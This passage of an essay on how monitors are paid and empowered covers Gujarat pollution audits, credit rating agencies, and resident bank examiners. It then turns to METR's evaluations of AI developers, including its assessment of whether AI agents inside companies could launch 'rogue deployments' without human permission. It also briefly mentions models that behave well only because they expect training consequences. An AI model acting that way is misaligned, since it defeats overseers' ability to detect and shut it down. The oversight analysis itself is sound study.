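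Like Rahman's planted violations, the repeat measurements were a way to catch a monitor who had not looked. Pollution is easy to remeasure because a second team can return to the same chimney days later. But the second team is also a monitor, and the researchers warned that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. They put the scheme's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

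India has since adopted part of the design. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors and provide for debarring those who falsify data. But they leave fees to later guidelines and include audits that a plant commissions itself among an auditor's duties. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. If the guidelines let plants pay auditors directly, or if they set fees below the cost of measurement, the new system could reproduce much of the old one.

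### Credit ratings after borrowers began to pay

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P), for example, grades bonds from AAA down to D. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a manual that he sold to investors, and his competitors also sold their ratings to investors. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) describes how this model changed. From 1936, American regulators let banks buy only bonds that the agencies considered "investment grade", and regulators of insurers and pension funds later relied on ratings too. Borrowers therefore needed a rating to sell bonds to these institutions.

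Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the borrowers (known as issuers) and to publish the ratings free. White suggested that the photocopier was another likely reason for the change, since investors could now copy a manual instead of buying it. The conflict of interest was already obvious in 1968, when S&P decided to charge issuers of municipal bonds. A reporter asked one of its vice-presidents whether the fees might create a conflict, and he said they would not.

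Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different people. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared their ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimated saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or that had weaker credit.

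*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation, that issuers who paid an agency also gave it better information. It found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could fit this explanation too, because inside information may be most useful for weaker borrowers. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others. It would raise ratings on average only if the agency had been giving lower ratings to borrowers it knew little about.

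Later evidence is harder to explain innocently. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The effect was larger among firms with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. A firm can do either without a bribe, because over the years it can learn what its raters look for.

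### Shopping for a rating

An issuer that dislikes its rating can threaten to take its business to another agency, a practice called rating shopping. Shopping can inflate ratings even without a threat. Suppose three honest agencies each independently rate a bond correctly half the time, one grade too high a quarter of the time and one grade too low a quarter of the time. If the issuer asks all three and publishes only the highest rating, it will be too high 58% of the time and too low less than 2% of the time.

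DeAngelo's argument about auditors suggests that a rating agency with thousands of small clients can refuse any one of them without losing much revenue. White wrote that the agencies had a reputation for toughness in the 1980s and 1990s, and that there were no noticeable cases of them giving in to issuers. The danger of giving in was greater in structured finance, where banks turn pools of mortgages or other loans into securities. A bank that brought many such deals was a much more valuable client than a company that sold bonds every few years.

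In 2005 the rating agencies earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance as from corporate bonds. A study summarised by the Review of Finance found that the agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security earned them the most. Duflo and colleagues also cited research on a single agency, which found that the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the staff who worked on new business. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some people inside the agency had a more accurate view of the risk than the original ratings reflected.

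Some issuers now buy private ratings, which the agency does not publish. Outsiders cannot compare these ratings with what happens to the bonds, so the agency risks less of its reputation. KBRA (2026), an agency that sells private ratings, reported that they were about as stable as its public ones, at 96.1% and 96% on its own measure. But stability only shows that an agency seldom changed its ratings, so a rating that starts too high and stays there also counts as stable.

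### When investors or the state pay

Charging investors removes the issuer's hold over the agency, but investors who have not paid can use a rating as soon as it leaks. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a model that investor payment is efficient if something prevents this free-riding, and that otherwise agencies produce too little information. The market has moved away from investor payment, as the model suggests. White found that by 2013 Egan-Jones was the only one of the ten SEC-recognised agencies that charged investors alone. Two others had each bought an investor-paid agency and were moving it towards charging issuers.

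Investors can also want inflated ratings. An insurer or bank usually has to hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so it gains from a generous rating on a bond that pays high interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that pays for a rating shares the bond's risk with its policyholders, who have no say in which agency it uses.

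After the financial crisis, Congress considered taking the choice of rating agency away from the firms that arrange structured securities. It dropped that proposal from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and told the SEC to study it instead. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, identified seven alternative ways to pay the agencies, none of which had been implemented. The SEC delivered its study in December 2012 and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step.

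The Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry group, still opposed an assignment system, arguing that a government-backed board would influence companies' borrowing costs, replace investors' judgement with its own and swap one conflict of interest for another. Its members have an interest in keeping the choice of agency, but the objection has some force, especially as governments are large issuers of bonds. Drawing lots limits the board's power over any single rating, though the board would still decide which agencies could enter the draw and when to exclude one.

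The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defended issuer payment in 2020 by pointing out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones, even in the mortgage market during the financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but all of their ratings could still have been too high.

The Gujarat accuracy pay would also be hard to copy for credit ratings. A college can check a pollution reading within days, but a bond may take years to default, and most never do. If one agency's bonds default 1% of the time and another's 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 bonds from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, which raises the number of bonds needed. If an agency gets work by lottery and nobody can measure its accuracy for years, it has little reason to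 do the work well.

### Five ways to pay a monitor

| Who pays | Whom the monitor fears to lose | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | The client | Lenient monitors win business | Issuer-paid ratings |
| The users | Paying subscribers | Free-riding, and users who want a biased answer | Moody's early manuals |
| A pooled fund with random assignment | The body that runs the pool | Little reason to work well unless someone checks accuracy | Gujarat experiment |
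| The state | The officials and politicians who control its budget and appointments | Political pressure or neglect | Gujarat's own inspectors |
| Donors | The donors | Findings may follow the donors' concerns, and grants end | Grant-funded nonprofits |

The pooled fund has the best direct evidence behind it, but its success depended on who ran it. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and they wanted accurate reports. A permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget, and an administrator that also wants accurate reports. If an industry association ran the pool, auditors would again have a reason to please the industry, even though no single plant could dismiss them.

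State payment frees the monitor from its clients but makes it dependent on a government that may want to protect the industry or may not care. A public monitor can also do poor work despite having no clients to lose, as the SEC did when it failed to verify Madoff's trades. The staff of a public monitor may have secure jobs whether or not they find anything.

Donors can fund work that nobody else would buy, and the monitor does not have to sell its findings. But donors usually give because they are worried about a particular danger, so a monitor that keeps finding nothing wrong may struggle to renew its grants. This pushes the monitor toward reporting problems, the opposite of the pressure from a client's fee. A donor may also have investments or friendships in the industry, which could bias the findings either way.

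A monitor also needs access to the firm, whoever pays it. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, yet about 30% filed none in a given year, and the researchers suspected that under the old rules these included some especially dirty plants. Where no law requires a firm to admit its monitor, the monitor also has to worry that the firm will withdraw access, even if the firm pays it nothing.

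## Resident bank examiners: supervisors who work inside the firm

American law requires banks to admit government examiners and answer their questions. Teams of examiners work full time at the largest banks, and Amodei cited them as a precedent for embedded evaluators.

Deposit insurance weakens the threat that kept Diamond's banker careful. A federal fund covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless one. The fund bears the loss if the bank fails, and examiners watch the banks largely on its behalf.

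### What an examiner can do

Several agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund.

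Under the law set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, the Comptroller sends examiners to national banks as often as he thinks necessary. They may look into all of a bank's affairs, question its officers under oath, and examine its affiliates (the other companies in its group). If an affiliate refuses to be examined, the bank faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day and can lose its charter.

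According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), each large bank has a full-time examiner-in-charge, supported by a team. The examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it has enough cash to pay people who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall score. A poor score can raise a bank's insurance premium and stop it from buying other banks.

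Examiners who find a weakness usually begin with a written notice called a "matter requiring attention". If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the agency can issue a binding order, fine the bank or its managers, or ban individuals from banking. Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), banks that disagree can appeal.

The OCC pays for this supervision by charging the banks. The Comptroller sets the charges to cover the agency's costs, and the money does not count as government funds. So the bank pays its monitor, as most audited firms do, but it does not choose the examiner, negotiate the fee or decide whether to pay. It can, however, change its supervisor by changing its charter. Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a more lenient reputation and which Congress later abolished. Because the OCC loses the fees of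 any bank that leaves, it has an incentive to be lenient, though a weaker one than an auditor has.

Examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own rating. The main justification is that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. The Comptroller may publish an examination report on a national bank that has ignored its recommendations for 120 days, but only after giving the bank 90 days' notice. Secrecy also protects the examiners, because outsiders cannot tell whether they are doing their job until a bank fails.

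### Does examination change what banks do?

A badly planned office move in the 1980s offered a better test of supervision than comparing closely examined banks with lightly examined ones, which would be misleading because examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised savings and loans, lenders that took in savings and mostly made home loans. It ordered its regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, to move to Dallas. Bank Director reported that 37 of the 48 supervisory staff left rather than move. The two remaining field agents had almost 500 institutions to cover, in a region about twice the size of Texas.

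Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these institutions with savings and loans elsewhere that followed the same rules. With fewer examiners, the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones. In 1986 the Board sent in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks. An earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

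The price of oil collapsed in the same year and badly hurt the Texan economy, which could also explain some of the failures and the end of the lending boom. But Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor, so the region's economy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The size of the effect may differ at healthy banks, because many savings and loans were close to insolvency in the 1980s and, as Diamond pointed out, a banker who expects to fail soon has little reason to be careful. The study also compares ordinary examination with almost none, so it cannot show whether an examiner who stays at a bank does better than one who visits.

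*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* studies the effects of supervisory attention, using the fact that the Federal Reserve's regional offices give more of it to the largest banks in their own districts. A bank may therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size in a district with bigger ones. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

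Examiners also differ in strictness. Most state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. The rotation follows a timetable, which keeps banks from choosing the easier examiner or examiners from choosing the healthier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners at the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study's data covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

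Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of this by raising ratings more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Strict examiners are not necessarily accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with relatively lenient state examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

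In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues named industry capture as a possible cause of the differences between states. In the 2013 version they instead attributed the gap between state and federal examiners to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door", in which regulators go easy on banks that might later hire them. If they are right, a monitor can be too lenient because it lacks resources or has another aim, such as keeping local credit flowing, even without corruption.

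### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, supervises many of the largest American banking groups. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong there before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and wrote a 27-page report, which became public years later through a lawsuit.

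Common Dreams (2014) reported that some interviewees thought supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were slower to look for problems and pursue them. One supervisor said he had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job". But much of the trouble came from inside the New York Fed, where managers made decisions by consensus, several layers of review weakened the findings, and examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. CU Times (2014) reported that some interviewees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the staff who dealt with the banks.

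These are opinions from interviews, so they cannot show how often examiners dropped valid findings. They do suggest two separate causes, which are that examiners grew friendly with bankers and that their own managers softened what they wrote. Moving examiners out of the banks might reduce the first problem but would not fix the second.

A lawsuit by Carmen Segarra made the report public. The New York Fed had hired her in 2011 to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. CU Times reported her claim that she lost her job for following Beim's recommendations when the agency did not. She had also secretly recorded meetings, and ProPublica and public radio broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014. In one,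 a senior Fed official called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the Fed did not block it.

The New York Fed strongly denied that its culture was unchanged. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. The recordings are good evidence of how one team talked about one bank, but they do not establish why she lost her job or whether other teams behaved the same way. In *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a senator complained that former employees had also come forward about the team examining JPMorgan.

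### Silicon Valley Bank: problems found but not fixed

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from start-ups and their investors. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, so these customers, unlike ordinary savers, had a strong reason to withdraw their money if the bank looked weak. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

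Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to get the weaknesses they did find fixed quickly.

The supervisors had the legal power to enter the bank, see its records and give it orders. In August 2022 they lowered its rating and began to prepare an enforcement action, but they still hadn't issued it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

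The review also blamed an earlier policy shift that it said had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called this part the most interesting but also the most nebulous. Barr wanted stricter rules than his predecessor, so he had a reason to favour this explanation. Still, the law firm Shearman noted that the Federal Reserve released a large set of confidential supervisory papers with the review. Outsiders could therefore check parts of the account, which they could not have done while the bank was open.

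### Remedies

The OCC periodically moves examiners-in-charge to other banks to keep them objective. The drawback, as Tirole's argument implies, is that a newcomer knows less. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned but not carried out examinations of the JPMorgan office that later lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades. The New York Fed's team had also lost much of its knowledge of that office in a reorganisation.

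A more drastic remedy is to move examiners out of the banks. According to American Banker, a team of international regulators recommended this for the largest banks in 2013, after the Comptroller asked them to review the OCC. The OCC's handbook, as revised in 2022, still assigns examiners to work full time at those banks. Off-site examiners would socialize less with bank staff, but they would also miss the informal conversations that are one of the main reasons for working on site.

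Cooling-off rules are meant to limit the revolving door. Under a 2004 federal law, a senior examiner who has recently spent at least two months in charge of examining a bank may not take a job there for a year after leaving the agency. The finding by Agarwal and colleagues on revolving doors suggests that such rules may do little to reduce leniency, at least among state supervisors.

Inspectors general check the supervisors. When a bank failure causes the insurance fund a large loss, the law requires the responsible agency's inspector general to investigate how the agency supervised the bank. Krasa and Villamil proposed the same approach, in which principals check the monitor only when the monitor fails. It suits banking because a bank failure is hard to hide, but the investigation comes after the loss, and an inspector general can only recommend changes.

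Little direct evidence exists on whether any of these remedies makes examiners at the biggest banks stricter or more accurate. There are few such banks, and they rarely fail, so researchers would struggle to detect even a large effect.

Political change may matter more than any of them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) explains that in October 2025 the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to procedure and paperwork. The OCC and FDIC have also raised the threshold for findings. A Reuters article in the Miami Herald described the changes as the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since the 2008 crisis. Supporters can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors issued a long list of findings but nobody dealt with the main danger in time. Critics say the changes together will weaken the financial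 system, and they can cite the same bank because its supervisors were already too slow to act.

### What an invited evaluator lacks

| | Bank examiner | Evaluator invited by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Legal right | The company's permission |
| Evidence | All the bank's affairs, and answers under oath | What the company agrees to show |
| Related companies | Can examine them | Needs their agreement |
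| Problems found | Can lead to orders, fines, bans or loss of the charter | Can advise, publish or resign |
| Fees | Compulsory | Voluntary, or paid by donors |
| Publication | Usually secret | Usually public, with agreed redactions |

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected Amodei's comparison with banking because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection is right about legal power, since an examiner can keep working inside a bank for years even if the bank doesn't want them there.

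The evaluator's only advantage over a bank examiner may be that it can publish its findings. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not know about its 31 open supervisory findings. An evaluator that publishes can warn the public and let other experts judge its work before anything goes wrong. The usual argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that disclosure could start a run. AI developers have no depositors, so that argument does not apply to them, though the arguments about security and trade secrets still do.

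## METR: a donor-funded monitor inside AI companies

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. It has no legal right of access to any company, and it does not charge the companies that give it access.

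METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its early work measured what AI agents could do. When some people took its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude for audits, METR replied that it had not audited anyone and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It wanted to design tests that governments, auditors or a company's own staff could use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a more ambitious plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

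### Donations and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

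METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The second rule matters because an employee who owns shares in a developer would gain from a lenient report. No developer can therefore threaten METR's budget the way a client can threaten an auditor's.

Developers do give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models. METR describes the amount as significant. The tokens save METR money because its tests involve running models many times, though it cannot use them to pay salaries.

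Access matters more to METR than the tokens. DeAngelo's auditor could refuse one client because it had many others, but METR exists to study the handful of companies that train frontier models. If one of them shut METR out, METR would lose no income, but it could no longer study that company from the inside.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an example from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Readers can take the offer into account because METR disclosed it, but they cannot know whether METR disclosed every such tie.

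METR also holds secrets that belong to several rival companies, so it needs good security. A serious leak would give every developer a good reason to show METR less. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive. It called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

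### The pilot with four developers

In February 2026 METR began its first assessment of several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and it covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report.

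METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR assessed what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one that would hold up well against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

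The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval, so the pilot gave it more independence. But METR listed the pilot's weaknesses and warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

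The most serious was that any company could leave without the public finding out. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, a company could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce it. If two of five companies left such an exercise after reading alarming private reports, the public report would cover only the other three and make the industry look better than it is. Four companies appear in the published report, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. Without the option to leave quietly, some companies might never have joined, because nobody had run such an exercise before and they couldn't predict what METR would find.

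METR also let companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. A good auditor would also leave out weak and irrelevant accusations. The difficulty is that METR decided what counted as defensible while hoping the same companies would invite it back.

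The lack of comparisons between companies matters because METR's main power is publicity. Readers who learn only that agents at four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments cannot tell which company has the weakest safeguards. Each company then has little reason to fear for its reputation, and customers and regulators cannot press the worst performer to catch up.

### Terms that changed from job to job

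The terms under which METR works did not improve steadily after the pilot. They depended on the job, even with the same company.

| METR's work | What it saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, published in May 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information | Redact non-public information, or leave the pilot silently |
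| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days' use of the model | Review and edit METR's draft |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information |

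The September test led to a summary that Anthropic published alongside its model. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then edit it, and that METR approved the result. Readers could not see what had changed between the two versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

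Anthropic therefore used this veto very lightly. Even an unused veto can influence what an evaluator writes, because the evaluator knows a harsh report might never appear. Readers who see only the published reports also cannot tell how often a company uses its veto. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's later work to be done under different terms.

### Six people inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to six METR staff, whom it likened to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish. Anthropic's conditions for choosing an evaluator included independence, which rules out owning shares in the company being evaluated. They also included expertise, such as knowing that a test can mislead when a model behaves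 well only because it expects its behaviour to affect its training.

METR's largest project inside Anthropic had started two months earlier. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This speed-up was the first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

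Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and that METR had more access than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Anthropic also cancelled one part of METR's work, a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the cancellation, but the public did not learn how Anthropic divided its computing power. The timing does not settle why Anthropic cancelled the check, because the company knew its own figures and could have predicted what METR would find.

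### What METR found

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can clearly tell whether an answer is right. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

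When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that new hires were probably the biggest factor. Another said AI made it possible to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to set up.

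Staff also voted in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the computers to finish it, so a company can have much faster workers without improving its models much faster.

The assessment also let the public compare Anthropic's published statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested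 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Such wording matters because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR disclose this, because it had the right to keep such non-public information out of METR's text.

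### What a reader can still check

Anthropic used that right extensively elsewhere, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration.

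Readers can check who paid for METR's work, how long it took, what kinds of data the staff saw and which conflicts they disclosed. METR also published the range from 1.1 to 2.9, which shows how much the benchmark result depends on METR's assumptions. Anyone can run public benchmarks on the models that Anthropic has released.

The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's chart includes the unreleased models, so readers can see the trend, but nobody outside Anthropic can run those models to confirm the scores.

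Two of the most important conclusions are even harder to check. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration rests on a judgement about evidence that it could not fully publish. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to the future, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

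These redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR said that they must do so "much more than would be ideal".

Nobody repeated METR's work the way engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. A second evaluator with the same access could separately analyse a sample of the redacted evidence and publish whether it reached a similar figure, without revealing the evidence. Readers would then know whether the result depended on one team's judgement.

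### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

SE Gyges published the essay in September, before Anthropic announced the embedding, and answered no to the question in its title. Gyges raised concerns about METR's independence, its size, and Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access.

SE Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI labs. SE Gyges argued that if the law held METR to the standard for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

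This concern fits Tirole's view that most favours to a monitor would not be money. METR's ban on company money does not address friendship or the hope of a job at a developer. The usual remedy is to rotate staff, but that is difficult when few people know enough about frontier models to do the work and many of them know one another.

METR's published record allows a partial test of whether these ties have softened its judgement. In May METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought showed little because few people answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing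 answer to one question as a "no".

METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published its original review beside an updated one, which let readers see what it had objected to before the changes.

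An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written this. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion in May and did so again in November, agreeing that the risk from the July models was low. An honest evaluator would do this if Anthropic was right, but a slightly lenient one might too, and would look independent by criticising the reasoning while accepting the conclusion. The difference would show only when a company reaches a wrong conclusion that matters and the evaluator has to contradict it.

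Donors could also push METR toward overstating risk, because many presumably give out of concern about dangerous AI. There is little sign of this so far. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, and according to Mowshowitz the assessment's result surprised METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR had been looking for an alarming number to please its donors, its staff probably would not have predicted such a small one.

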